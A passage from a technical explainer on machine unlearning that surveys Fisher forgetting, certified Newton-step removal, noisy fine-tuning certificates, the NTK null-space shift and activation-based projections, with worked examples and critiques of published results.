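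Researchers still use Fisher forgetting as a baseline, often in modified form. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) estimates the Fisher information as elastic weight consolidation does, because the original implementation needs too much memory. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) reports that a newer method matches the forgetting of a Fisher baseline in far less time, but it describes that baseline as inverting the Fisher matrix to approximate the effect of removing data, which sounds closer to a Newton step than to pure noise. Results also depend heavily on the scale, the exponent and the clipping, so you can learn little about the method from a single row of results for "Fisher". A fairer comparison would vary the noise and plot retain accuracy against forgetting, as Golatkar and colleagues did in both papers by plotting test error against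 the remaining information.

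## Newton steps with noise, and when they come with a guarantee

Fisher forgetting keeps the noise from Golatkar and colleagues' derivation but drops the Newton step. Another line of work keeps both and adds a proof. The Newton step moves the weights close to those of the retrained model, the proof bounds the remaining distance, and the noise is just large enough to hide it. Guo and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 as certified removal, with a practical method for linear classifiers.

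### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ. Let U be the weights after unlearning, and R the weights of a reference model that never used the forget set, usually the retrained model with the same kind of noise. For every set A of possible weights,

P(U ∈ A) ≤ e^ε P(R ∈ A) + δ,

and the same holds with U and R swapped. Suppose an investigator thinks at first that unlearning and retraining are equally likely. If δ is negligible and ε = 0.1, nothing in the weights can make the investigator more than about 52% sure of either. The limit is 73% for ε = 1 and 99% for ε = 5, which is hardly a limit at all. δ is roughly the probability that this protection fails, and a typical value is 10⁻⁵.

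Like the condition for complete forgetting, the inequality does not require the model to be accurate, so a certificate is useful only when considered with the certified model's accuracy.

### The leftover gradient

Write the Newton step as δw = −H⁻¹g, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the retain-set loss at the original weights. The step would bring the gradient to exactly zero if the Hessian were constant. If the Hessian instead changes by at most M per unit of distance, the leftover gradient is no longer than ½M‖δw‖². And if the loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, the edited weights lie within

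M‖δw‖² / (2μ)

of the retrained weights. This argument requires three assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex (μ > 0), which a penalty on large weights can ensure. The Hessian must change smoothly. And no single example may have an unlimited gradient, because otherwise one deletion could require an arbitrarily long step. Under these assumptions, deleting one of n examples moves the weights by about 1/n and leaves an error of about 1/n².

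Guo and colleagues hide the leftover gradient by adding a noise term bᵀw to the loss before training, where b is a random vector. If the Newton step leaves a gradient r, the edited weights are exactly those that minimise the retain-set loss with b − r in place of b. When b is random enough, nobody can tell b − r from b, or the edited weights from retrained ones. The leftover gradients add up over successive deletions, and once their total exceeds what the noise can hide, the organisation has to retrain.

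*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead adds Gaussian noise to the finished weights. By a standard formula, a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε times the remaining distance is sufficient, which is 4.84 times the distance for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

### A deletion in ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With a single weight w, the loss here is ½Σ(y − wx)² + ½w². For the three examples (x, y) = (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 5), the Hessian is 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 and the best weight is (2 + 6 + 10)/10 = 1.8. Deleting the third example gives a retain-set Hessian of 6 and a retain-set gradient of 6w − 8, so the retrained weight is 8/6 ≈ 1.333.

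| Edit | New weight | Leftover gradient | Distance from retrained | Noise needed (ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.800 | 2.80 | 0.467 | 2.26 |
| Step with the old Hessian, 10 | 1.520 | 1.12 | 0.187 | 0.90 |
| Step with the retain-set Hessian, 6 | 1.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct Newton step needs no noise because the loss is quadratic. The step with the outdated Hessian needs noise more than half the size of the weight, mainly because the data set is tiny. With 100 copies of each retained example, the error falls to 0.00006 and the noise to 0.0003.

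Computing the last two columns requires retraining, so in practice a certificate replaces the true distance with an upper limit, which is the leftover gradient divided by a guaranteed curvature. If the penalty's curvature of 1 were the only guarantee here, the limit for the second row would be 1.12 instead of 0.187, and the noise would be six times as large.

Even the exact step has rounding error when a computer runs it, but certificates assume perfect arithmetic, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*. A service that processes many deletions updates its stored Hessian each time, and the rounding errors build up. Its weights can then solve the stored equations perfectly and still be too far from the retrained ones. Zhao and colleagues calculate an upper bound on this distance that includes the rounding, and withhold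 the model if the bound is too high. In their tests, checking only the stored equations let through models that broke the required limit, while their method did not let through any such models.

### How much noise convex models need

When noise is added to d weights, its total length is about √d times its standard deviation in each weight. For a ResNet-18's 11 million weights, noise at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would be about 16,000 times as long as the distance it hides. In a convex model, a few more optimisation steps make that distance tiny, so little noise is needed. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves that ε, δ and the target accuracy affect the number of steps only through a logarithm. The share of data removed and the strength of the penalty affect it much more.

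One Newton step can be too few when a model has about as many weights as training examples. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that the noise needed after one step spoils the model's predictions. Shang and colleagues study the same setting with deletions that arrive one after another. One step per deletion is enough if the organisation keeps a private noise-free copy of the weights and certifies each released model separately. It needs two steps if it discards the private copy or certifies the whole sequence of releases together, and three if it does both. The results for a single step probably differ because the earlier work uses a kind of Laplace noise whose length grows in proportion to the number of weights rather than its square root.

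Certifying the whole sequence matters because an attacker can compare successive releases. Doing so for T deletions requires noise √T times as large, which is ten times as large for a hundred deletions.

Better proofs can reduce the noise a certificate requires. Many certificates take their calibration from differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect a published result. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) argues that this calibration is stricter than necessary, because differential privacy has to allow for every possible data set, while unlearning only has to hide the difference between models that share the same retain set. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) goes further and adapts the noise to the example being removed. However, *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth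 Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) proves nearly tight limits on accuracy and shows that allowing δ above zero barely improves them.

Fisher forgetting instead sets its noise scale by trying different values and looking at the results. Jia and colleagues searched between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. In Golatkar and colleagues' bound for 100 forgotten faces, the original and retrained weights are about 81 standard deviations of the noise apart. By the formula above, a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would require them to be about 0.2 standard deviations apart, which would take noise nearly 400 times as large. The obstacle to a certificate is that Fisher forgetting has no proven limit on the remaining error. The Fisher shape of the noise is not an obstacle, because a Gaussian certificate can use noise of any fixed shape if the remaining error is measured in the same units.

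### Why deep networks break the assumptions

A deep network's loss is not convex. Where it curves downwards, a Newton step goes uphill. If the gradient is 1 and the curvature is −2, the step is +0.5, which raises the loss. A small leftover gradient no longer means the retrained weights are nearby, because a network has many minima. Swapping two hidden units, for example, gives different weights that compute the same function. Common activation functions also have kinks, where the Hessian jumps.

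The usual workaround is to freeze a network trained on public data and apply unlearning only to a linear classifier on top. The certificate then covers the whole model, since the frozen part never used the private data. This approach does not help if the deletion request concerns data used to train the frozen part.

*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies approximate Newton steps to full networks. On three networks, the method's forget-set scores were in most cases the closest to the retrained model's. But according to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), its guarantee requires a smooth loss and a known value for the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a unique best model. Ordinary networks have no unique best model, so the guarantee does not cover them, and the evidence that the method works on them is experimental.

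### Influence unlearning

Jia and colleagues use the step without any noise or certificate and call it influence unlearning. If k of N training examples are to go, their formula amounts to

Δw = (k/N) H⁻¹ (ḡ_f − ḡ_r),

where ḡ_f and ḡ_r are the average gradients on the forget set and the retain set. The step raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, and it moves furthest in flat directions. H is the Hessian on all the training data, as in the second row of the ridge table. Earlier versions simply removed the forgotten examples' weight from the loss. Jia and colleagues also increase the retained examples' weights so that the total stays at 1, which they found can improve the results.

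For H⁻¹ they use an approximation from network pruning, *WoodFisher* (2020), which replaces the Hessian with the empirical Fisher. It starts from a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, whose inverse is simply I/λ. It then adds the training examples one at a time. If F is the matrix so far and g is the next example's gradient, the new inverse is

F⁻¹ − F⁻¹ggᵀF⁻¹ / (N + gᵀF⁻¹g).

This never requires inverting a large matrix directly. But in a well-fitted network the empirical Fisher nearly vanishes and λI dominates, so the step is close to plain gradient ascent on the forget set. In the *WoodFisher* tests, the approximation predicted the loss accurately in directions that matter for pruning, but those may not be the directions that matter for unlearning.

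The table gives Jia and colleagues' average results, in percent, for forgetting one CIFAR-10 class with a ResNet-18.

| | Retrained | Influence unlearning | Fisher forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 0.0 | 12.2 | 20.1 |
| Forget set judged non-members | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Retain accuracy | 100 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| Test accuracy | 94.8 | 91.4 | 94.2 |
| Average gap to retrained | – | 5.4 | 5.3 |

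The average gaps are almost equal, but influence unlearning forgets more of the class and damages the rest more. It took about 3 minutes, compared with 43 for retraining. Both methods improved when Jia and colleagues first pruned 95% of the network's weights. Influence unlearning then left 0.5% accuracy on the forgotten class, and its average gap to an equally sparse retrained network was 1.1 points.

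### Guarantees for neural networks

Most certified methods for neural networks replace the Newton step with noisy fine-tuning on the retain set, as the survey *SoK* (2026) describes. *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also adds noise at every step of the original training. It unlearns by continuing the same process without the forgotten examples, and ε shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The proof covers smooth non-convex losses, but the guaranteed rate depends on a constant that contains an exponential. For weights confined to a ball of radius 1, a step size of 0.01 and a noise setting of 0.03, the exponent is over 200,000, so the guaranteed progress per step is practically zero.

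Chien and colleagues therefore tested only logistic regression, where much better bounds hold. A single step was enough to unlearn one example, compared with 10,000 steps for retraining, and accuracy stayed close to the retrained model's. The method cannot certify a network already trained without noise.

Koloskova and colleagues make no assumptions about the loss or the original training. They shrink the weights, if necessary, to a maximum length C₀, then repeat the update

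w ← w − γ(clip(g) + λw) + noise,

where g is the gradient on retained data, clip shortens it to at most C₁, γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Clipping limits how far apart two runs can start and how much they can diverge at each step, so the noise can hide the difference whatever the loss looks like. Adding all the noise at once for C₀ = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would take a standard deviation of about 194 per weight. Spreading it over 30 steps reduced this to 0.25 per step in one CIFAR-10 experiment with a network of 20,000 weights.

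Even so, accuracy fell to almost zero. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set then restored it, reaching 50% after 23 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 30 for retraining. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the noisy network still held useful information from its original training. Their settings make this doubtful. With γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, each step halves the existing weights, so 30 steps shrink the original ones to about a billionth of their size. The clipped gradients can contribute a length of at most 0.2, while the noise from a single step has a length of about 35. The faster recovery may be due more to a good random starting point than to information kept from the original training.

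Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, give a general argument that supports the same conclusion. The proof covers any two starting networks within the clipping limit, including an untrained one. If unlearning and fine-tuning from the trained network missed some accuracy target in 5% of runs, then at ε = 1 the same procedure from random weights would miss it in at most about 14%. A procedure with a certificate this broad therefore cannot be both accurate and much faster than retraining, because it would then also be a faster way to train from scratch.

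The results on larger models fit this argument. Koloskova and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 trained on public images and applied unlearning to a three-layer classifier on top. Unlearning took 32 epochs to reach 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and retraining took 34. Training with differential privacy from the start never exceeded 20%, even with a far weaker guarantee of ε = 50. When Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to a whole ViT-Tiny, a small transformer network for images, its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of fine-tuning.

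Dolgova and Stich make two changes. They add noise to one block of weight directions at a time, which disturbs the network less at each step. They also replace the worst-case distance between starting networks with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained ones. After their method removed one CIFAR-10 class, the network misclassified every forgotten image and scored 83.4% on test images, compared with 86.1% for the retrained model. Unlearning took under a minute, while retraining took 46 minutes. Some uncertified methods in their comparison score above 95% on test images. Those scores must come from a test set without the forgotten class, because a network that misclassifies every image from one of the ten classes cannot exceed 90% on the full set.

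The certificate now depends on a distance estimated from ten pairs of training runs, one run in each pair with the deleted data and one without. If all ten distances fall below some limit, we can be 95% confident only that at most about 26% of such pairs would exceed it. Reducing that share to 10⁻⁵, the value of δ in the experiments, would take about 300,000 pairs.

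## Moving weights in the null space with the neural tangent kernel

A Newton step needs the inverse of the retain set's Hessian, which does not exist when a network has more weights than its training data can determine. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar and colleagues therefore replace the Hessian with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix that compares training examples rather than weights. They use it to calculate a single shift that moves the weights towards those of the retrained model and leaves the outputs on the retained data almost unchanged.

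### When the Hessian has no inverse

Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts training at (0, 0) and minimises squared error. The retained example is x = (1, 0) with label 1, and the example to forget is x = (1, 1) with label 3. Training on both gives the weights (1, 2), which fit both labels exactly. Training on the retained example alone gives (1, 0), because the second weight stays at 0 when x₂ = 0.

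The correct edit therefore shifts the weights by (0, −2), from (1, 2) to (1, 0). But the retain-set loss, ½(w₁ − 1)², is zero at both points, as it is wherever w₁ = 1. At (1, 2) its gradient is zero and so is its curvature in w₂, so a Newton step for w₂ would require dividing zero by zero.

The retain set's null space consists of the directions in weight space that, to first order, leave the network's outputs on the retain set unchanged. A deep network usually has a huge null space. For example, 500 images with five outputs each can constrain at most 2,500 directions out of millions. The position of the weights within the null space depends on where training started and which examples were used, so the forget set can leave traces there that do not show up in the retain-set loss.

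Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove a general version of this. Suppose a model fits every training example perfectly, and an unlearning method multiplies the loss gradients by some matrices and adds zero-mean noise. All the gradients are zero, so the edit is only noise. The result covers Newton steps, influence unlearning and gradient ascent. It assumes a loss that reaches its minimum when the fit is perfect, as squared error does. Under cross-entropy, the −log p loss of ordinary classifiers, the gradients shrink but never reach zero, so these methods can still change a real classifier's weights, but only using very small gradients.

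### Linearizing the network

Most image networks start from pretrained weights, and fine-tuning does not move them far. Over such a short distance, the outputs are roughly linear in the weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + J(x)(w − w₀).

Here w₀ is the pretrained weights, f₀(x) is the network's output with those weights, and J(x) contains the derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. The approximation is linear regression with these derivatives as features. *MUSO* (2024) also treats NTK-based unlearning this way. NTK theory shows that the approximation improves as networks get wider. Golatkar and colleagues do not assume extreme width. They rely on fine-tuning to keep the weights near w₀.

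Now stack the derivatives for all the training examples into one matrix J, with a row for each output. Gradient descent on squared error moves the weights only by adding up multiples of these rows, so the total movement is Jᵀa for some list of coefficients a. To fit the labels, the movement must cancel the initial errors e = y − f₀, which requires JJᵀa = e. Training therefore ends at

w₀ + JᵀΘ⁻¹e, with Θ = JJᵀ.

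Θ is the NTK matrix. Each entry is the inner product between the gradients of two outputs, and is large when a step that changes one output also changes the other. For N images and c classes, the matrix has Nc rows and columns, regardless of how many weights the network has. It can have an inverse only if there are at least as many weights as outputs, which is when the Hessian has no inverse.

### The shift that undoes the forget set

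Let the subscripts r and f mark the parts of these quantities that belong to the retain set and the forget set. A linearized network trained on the retain set alone would still have an error on the forget set of

e_f − K e_r, with K = Θ_fr Θ_rr⁻¹,

where K e_r is the change that training on the retained examples makes to the forget set's outputs. Adding the forget set to the training data has to remove this error without disturbing the retained outputs. To do both, training must use the forget set's gradients after stripping out everything they share with the retained ones. The matrix

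P = I − J_rᵀ Θ_rr⁻¹ J_r

does this by projecting any movement onto the retain set's null space. A movement of PJ_fᵀb changes the forget set's outputs by J_f P J_fᵀ b, so b must equal M(e_f − K e_r), where M = (Θ_ff − Θ_fr Θ_rr⁻¹ Θ_rf)⁻¹. To unlearn, one subtracts the same movement:

h(w) = w − P J_fᵀ M (e_f − K e_r).

If training on the retained examples alone would have given the network the right outputs for the forget set, the bracket is zero and the weights do not change. The size of the edit thus depends on what the network could learn only from the forget set.

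In the two-weight model, the forget example's gradient is (1, 1), and the projection turns it into (0, 1). K is 1, M is 1/(2 − 1) = 1, and the initial errors are e_f = 3 and e_r = 1. The shift is −(0, 1) × (3 − 1) = (0, −2), which moves the weights from (1, 2) to the correct values, (1, 0).

Golatkar and colleagues print a different equation, with a plus sign in both places, w + PJ_fᵀM(e_f + K e_r). The proof in their supplement contains two sign errors. It starts from f₀ − y instead of y − f₀, which reverses the whole shift, and its last line flips the sign of the retain-set term.

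| Version of the formula | Shift | New weights | Prediction for the forgotten example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct signs | (0, −2) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Starting error reversed | (0, +2) | (1, 4) | 5 |
| As printed, with both slips | (0, +4) | (1, 6) | 7 |

All three versions leave the retained prediction at exactly 1, so accuracy on the retain set would not reveal the mistake. The mistake probably didn't affect the original experiments, because the supplement describes calculating the two end points of linearized training separately and using their difference. *Fast-NTK* (2023) repeats the formula's plus sign between the two error terms and also has Θ_ff⁻¹ where Θ_rr⁻¹ belongs, which makes the matrix product undefined unless the forget and retain sets are the same size.

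For a linearized model that has finished training, the correct shift also has a much shorter form:

h(w) = w − P(w − w₀).

This form takes the weights' whole movement since pretraining and removes the component orthogonal to the gradients of the retained examples. In the example, P(1, 2) = (0, 2). The form needs only the pretrained weights and those gradients, not the labels or the forget set. It also makes the sign hard to get wrong.

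### From the formula to a real network

Golatkar and colleagues make several changes before using the shift on a real classifier. One is to make weight decay, which normally penalises large weights, pull the weights towards their pretrained values instead of zero. This helps keep the network in the region where the linear approximation holds. The altered decay also adds a constant μ to the diagonal of the kernel, so the projection no longer preserves the retained outputs exactly, even in a linear model.

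The penalty also adds μ to the diagonal of the Hessian, which makes the Hessian invertible. A Newton step on the penalised linear model then reaches exactly the same weights as the kernel formula, by a standard matrix identity. The kernel's practical advantage is therefore its smaller size. In the experiments it had about 2,400 rows, one for each retained output, whereas the Hessian has a row for every weight.

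Classifiers normally train with cross-entropy, for which the kernel should include the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. Leaving the curvature out worked better, perhaps because it is misleading once the network is very confident. Calculating the gradients at the trained weights instead of the pretrained ones also gave a better direction, although the two should agree if the network were linear.

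Linearized training points in roughly the right direction but usually stops short of where stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, ends up. Golatkar and colleagues correct the length with what they call the isosceles trapezium trick. They calculate the end points of linearized training with and without the forget set, and use the line between them as the short side of a trapezium. The real trained weights form one corner of the long side, which is parallel to the short one and has length

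‖w_lin(retain) − w_lin(all)‖ + 2 sin α ‖w_lin(all) − w‖,

where α is half the angle between the two sloping sides. The shift keeps its direction and takes on this length. If SGD moved the weights 50% further from their pretrained values than linearized training did, in the same direction, the shift becomes 50% longer.

After shifting the weights, the method adds Gaussian noise with covariance λF⁻¹, as in Fisher forgetting. This noise only has to cover errors in the linear approximation, so less of it should be needed.

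### White-box and black-box bounds

An attacker who has the weights can examine all of them, including their position in the null space. Someone who can only send images to an online service sees nothing but outputs. Golatkar and colleagues bound the information available in each case. Let Δw be the difference between the shifted and retrained weights, and let Σ and Σ₀ be the covariances of the noise added to each. The white-box bound, for an attacker with the weights, is the average of

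Δwᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ Δw + d(Σ, Σ₀),

where d measures the mismatch between the two noise distributions and is zero if they are the same. For k dimensions, d = tr(ΣΣ₀⁻¹) − log|ΣΣ₀⁻¹| − k. The paper's main text adds the logarithm instead of subtracting it, but the proof has the correct sign.

The black-box bound replaces the weights with the outputs on the images that the attacker submits. If Δf is the difference between the two models' outputs and J_x contains the output gradients for the submitted images, the bound is the average of

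Δfᵀ (J_x Σ₀ J_xᵀ)⁻¹ Δf

plus the corresponding mismatch term. Its dimension is the number of outputs observed instead of the number of weights. Moving the weights within the null space can therefore change the white-box bound enormously and the black-box bound very little.

The two-weight model shows how much depends on the query. If noise of variance 1 is added to each weight without the shift, the weights are centred on (1, 2) instead of (1, 0), and the white-box bound is 2² = 4 nats.

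| Query | Gap between outputs | Variance of the output noise | Black-box bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the retained example | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1), the forgotten example | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1), a crafted input | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The crafted input leaks as much information as the weights themselves, even though the retained example leaks none. Similar outputs on ordinary images are therefore weak evidence that a network has forgotten. Golatkar and colleagues warn in particular about inputs for which the noise barely changes the output, because even a small difference between the models would stand out.

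In the experiments, the black-box bound for a single query was orders of magnitude smaller than the white-box bound at the same accuracy. Queries with forgotten images leaked more information than queries with retained or test images. It is not known whether unlimited queries would eventually reveal as much as the weights do. Both bounds, like the one for Fisher noise, require a retrained network for comparison. Adding noise only to the outputs or hiding one class is not acceptable even if the black-box bound is low, because the information would still be in the weights.

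### Forgetting 25 images out of 500

The experiments were small because of the kernel. Golatkar and colleagues took 100 training images from each of five classes in either CIFAR-10 or a set of celebrity faces, and tried to forget 25 of the 500. They describe the 25 as random, but all of them came from one class, so this is subclass forgetting. The networks were All-CNN and a ResNet-18, pretrained on the larger collections used for Fisher forgetting. They ran each experiment three times and did further tests on Tiny-ImageNet.

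Golatkar and colleagues show their results only as plots. After the NTK shift, the networks' error rates, relearn times and scores under a membership inference attack were all within or close to the range of the retrained networks. They also compared the network's outputs with the retrained network's at points along the line from the original weights to the shifted ones. The distance between the outputs on the forget set fell steadily all the way to the shifted weights, while the distance on the retain set hardly changed. This is good evidence that the shift has the right direction and roughly the right length.

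*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 25-image experiment with the public code for both methods. The table gives the average error rates it reports, in percent.

| Network and data | Measure | Retrained | NTK | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Forget error | 28.8 | 22.4 | 4.8 |
| | Retain error | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
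| | Test error | 24.9 | 24.4 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-18, faces | Forget error | 4.8 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| | Retain error | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| | Test error | 5.8 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | Forget error | 28.8 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| | Retain error | 0.1 | 0.2 | 31.8 |
| | Test error | 24.4 | 24.2 | 42.6 |
| All-CNN, faces | Forget error | 4.7 | 3.3 | 39.3 |
| | Retain error | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.1 |
| | Test error | 4.6 | 4.5 | 52.5 |

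The NTK shift did almost no damage in any of the four settings, as expected of a movement in the null space. How much the network forgot is less certain. One image is 4% of the forget set, so the gap between 22.4% and 28.8% is fewer than two images, and the standard deviation for the NTK result was 9.2 points. On the faces, even the retrained networks misclassified only about one of the 25 images, so error rates there are a weak measure of forgetting. The clearest shortfall was with All-CNN on CIFAR-10, where the shifted network misclassified about half as many forgotten images as the retrained one.

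Kurmanji and colleagues conclude that NTK forgetting performs poorly across the board. But in this experiment they wanted the highest possible error on the forget set, as one might when removing a harmful bias. Their own method, SCRUB, reached 40.8% error on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet and ranked well above the NTK shift. If the aim is instead to match the retrained network's 28.8%, the NTK shift came closest of all the methods they tested in that setting.

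A harder test supports their criticism better. They swapped the labels of 50 images in each of two CIFAR-10 classes, trained on the 500 images, and tried to forget the 100 with wrong labels. The original ResNet put 92 of the two classes' 200 test images in the wrong one of the two, and the retrained one only 18. After the NTK shift the number was still 52, and after Fisher forgetting it was 79. The shift therefore removed only a little over half of the confusion that retraining removed, and less than 40% with All-CNN. The forget set was now a fifth of the data, and wrong labels change a network's weights much more than correct ones do. Kurmanji and colleagues suspect that such methods fail when the retrained weights are not close to the original ones, which would explain this result.

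### The cost of the kernel

In the small experiments, with 475 retained images and five classes, the kernel has 2,375 rows and about 5.6 million entries, which take up 23 megabytes. For a retain set of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with ten classes, it has 450,000 rows and about 2 × 10¹¹ entries, or roughly 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. Doubling either the number of images or the number of classes quadruples the memory.

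Storing the gradients themselves would take even more memory. With the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, J_r would have about 5 × 10¹² entries and take up 20 terabytes, so a program would have to recalculate it in pieces. The running time that Golatkar and colleagues give is proportional to the number of weights times the number of kernel entries, which is about 2 × 10¹⁸ multiplications here. Retraining with 200 ordinary passes over the same images takes roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁶, so the one-shot edit would need over a hundred times as much computation.

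Golatkar and colleagues suggest calculating the projection incrementally, without holding all of it in memory, but they did not test this. A later version of *Fast-NTK* (2024) limits fine-tuning and unlearning to the batch-normalization layers of a convolutional network, which rescale its internal signals, or to prompts added to a transformer. This makes the gradients much shorter, but the kernel stays the same size because it still has a row for every retained output.

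Other methods keep the projection but use fewer retained examples. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) calculates a separate gradient for each example in a small retain set and removes those directions from the unlearning step. Block and colleagues look for the smallest weights they can reach without moving along the output gradients of a sample from each batch. In the two-weight model, the smallest weights reachable from (1, 2) without changing the retained output are (1, 0), which is the correct answer. Block and colleagues prove that this always works for linear models if "correct" means the smallest weights that fit the retained data.

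A projection computed from a sample protects only the examples in that sample, so Block and colleagues alternate it with ordinary training on retained data. In one experiment, they trained a small network on points from a sine curve mixed with false points at a constant height of 1.5, then tried to make it forget the false ones. After 100 passes, the largest distance between the network's output and the true curve was typically 1.07 with their method, 1.85 with ordinary fine-tuning and 27.7 with gradient ascent. Projections built from a layer's activations reduce the computation much further because they don't need a gradient for each output.

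### Training a network so that deletion is easy

The shift is only as good as the linear approximation to a network that trained in a non-linear way. In a sequel, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, avoid the approximation by training a linearized model in the first place. They divide the data into core data, which nobody will ever ask to delete, and user data, which may have to go. Core weights w_c learn from the core data by ordinary training and then stay fixed. A separate set of user weights u, one for each core weight in the linearized layers, learns from the user data. The model's output is

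f(x) = f_c(x) + J_c(x)u,

where f_c is the core network and J_c contains its output gradients. The outputs are linear in u but still highly non-linear in the image. The user weights minimise squared error plus a penalty ½μ‖u‖², so their loss is exactly quadratic and a single Newton step gives exactly the retrained user weights. Deleting all the user data at once is even simpler, because setting u to zero leaves the core network.

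The Hessian remains far too big to store, so Golatkar and colleagues find the Newton step by optimisation. If g is the gradient on the retained user data and H the corresponding Hessian, the step H⁻¹g is the vector v that minimises

½ vᵀHv − gᵀv.

For this model, vᵀHv is the sum of ‖J_c(x)v‖² over the retained images plus μ‖v‖². A modified forward pass computes J_c(x)v with about twice as much computation as a normal one. This avoids building H or the NTK matrix, so memory no longer grows with the square of the data set's size. SGD then finds v approximately, and the method subtracts v from the user weights and adds a little Gaussian noise to hide the remaining error.

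The experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet (over a million photographs), with six smaller image collections as user data. Golatkar and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the user data in ten successive requests. On the measures they plotted, including relearn time and a membership inference attack, the result was close to a model whose user weights were trained without those images. They report that each request needed only two or three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining, and put the speed-up at 16 to 25 times. However, their detailed settings list three passes for some collections and four for others, which would make the speed-up 12 to 17 times.

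They also prove a bound on the remaining information. The bound falls with more noise, more optimisation steps and a smaller share of deleted data, and it rises with the number of weights. However, the guaranteed rate is slow. Each step multiplies the part of the bound that depends on optimisation by 1 − μ²/β², where β is the largest curvature of the loss. If β is a thousand times μ, halving that part takes about 700,000 steps. The evidence that a few passes are enough therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

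Before training begins, the organisation must choose core data that will never be subject to a deletion request. Kurmanji and colleagues object that it often won't have such data, for example with medical images. For the aircraft and bird datasets, Golatkar and colleagues added 30% of the training images to the core data. On the aircraft, this improved both accuracy and forgetting compared with using ImageNet alone, but the added images can't be removed later.

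The network also needs different activation functions. A linearized standard ResNet-50 did only slightly better than a linear classifier on top of a frozen network, the usual workaround in certified unlearning. When Golatkar and colleagues switched to activation functions that keep a small slope for negative inputs, the linearized model's accuracy came close to that of ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. But they measured this accuracy with a weight penalty of 0.00001, and the forgetting experiments used 0.0005 or 0.001. A stronger penalty makes forgetting easier but can reduce accuracy, so the accuracy comparison does not apply directly to the models in the forgetting experiments.

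*Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the mixed-linear model in its neural network experiments, and *The Unseen Threat* (2026) includes the original NTK shift among its eleven baselines. Neither approach can remove data from a large network that has already been trained in the ordinary way, because the NTK shift would need too much memory and the mixed-linear model has to be in place from the start.

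## Projecting with layer activations instead of gradients

The NTK projection needs a row for every retained output because it works with the gradients of the whole network. Later methods project one layer at a time, using activations (the numbers a layer receives from the layer before it) instead of gradients. This makes the matrices small enough for ordinary networks.

### Why a layer's inputs are enough

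A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If the weights change by ΔW, the output changes by ΔWx, so the output is unchanged when ΔWx = 0. If every edited layer meets this condition for a retained image, and the biases and normalization layers stay fixed, the first layer gives the same output as before. The second layer then receives the same input and also gives the same output, and so on through the network. The prediction therefore stays exactly the same however far the weights move, whereas the NTK projection preserves outputs only to first order.

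Finding suitable changes requires only the sum of xxᵀ over the retained images, which a program can build up batch by batch. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to many small patches, so each patch counts as a separate x. In the widest layers of a ResNet-18, a patch has 4,608 numbers, so this matrix takes about 85 megabytes. Unlike the NTK matrix, it does not grow with the number of images or classes.

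### One layer, step by step

1. Pass retained images through the network and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R.
2. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD), R = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and the singular values in Σ measure how strongly the retained inputs use each one.
3. Put the k most used directions in a matrix M and calculate P = I − MMᵀ, which removes everything along those directions from a vector.
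4. Calculate the gradient G of a loss that rewards forgetting, update the weights by W ← W − ηGP, where η is the learning rate, and repeat.

For example, take a layer with two inputs, one output and weights (2, 1). The retained inputs (3, 4) and (6, 8) both lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The input to forget is (5, 0), and we want to lower its output. The gradient of that output is (5, 0), and P projects it to (3.2, −2.4). A step with η = 0.5 changes the weights to (0.4, 2.2).

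| | Weights | Output for (3, 4) | Output for (6, 8) | Output for (5, 0), to forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
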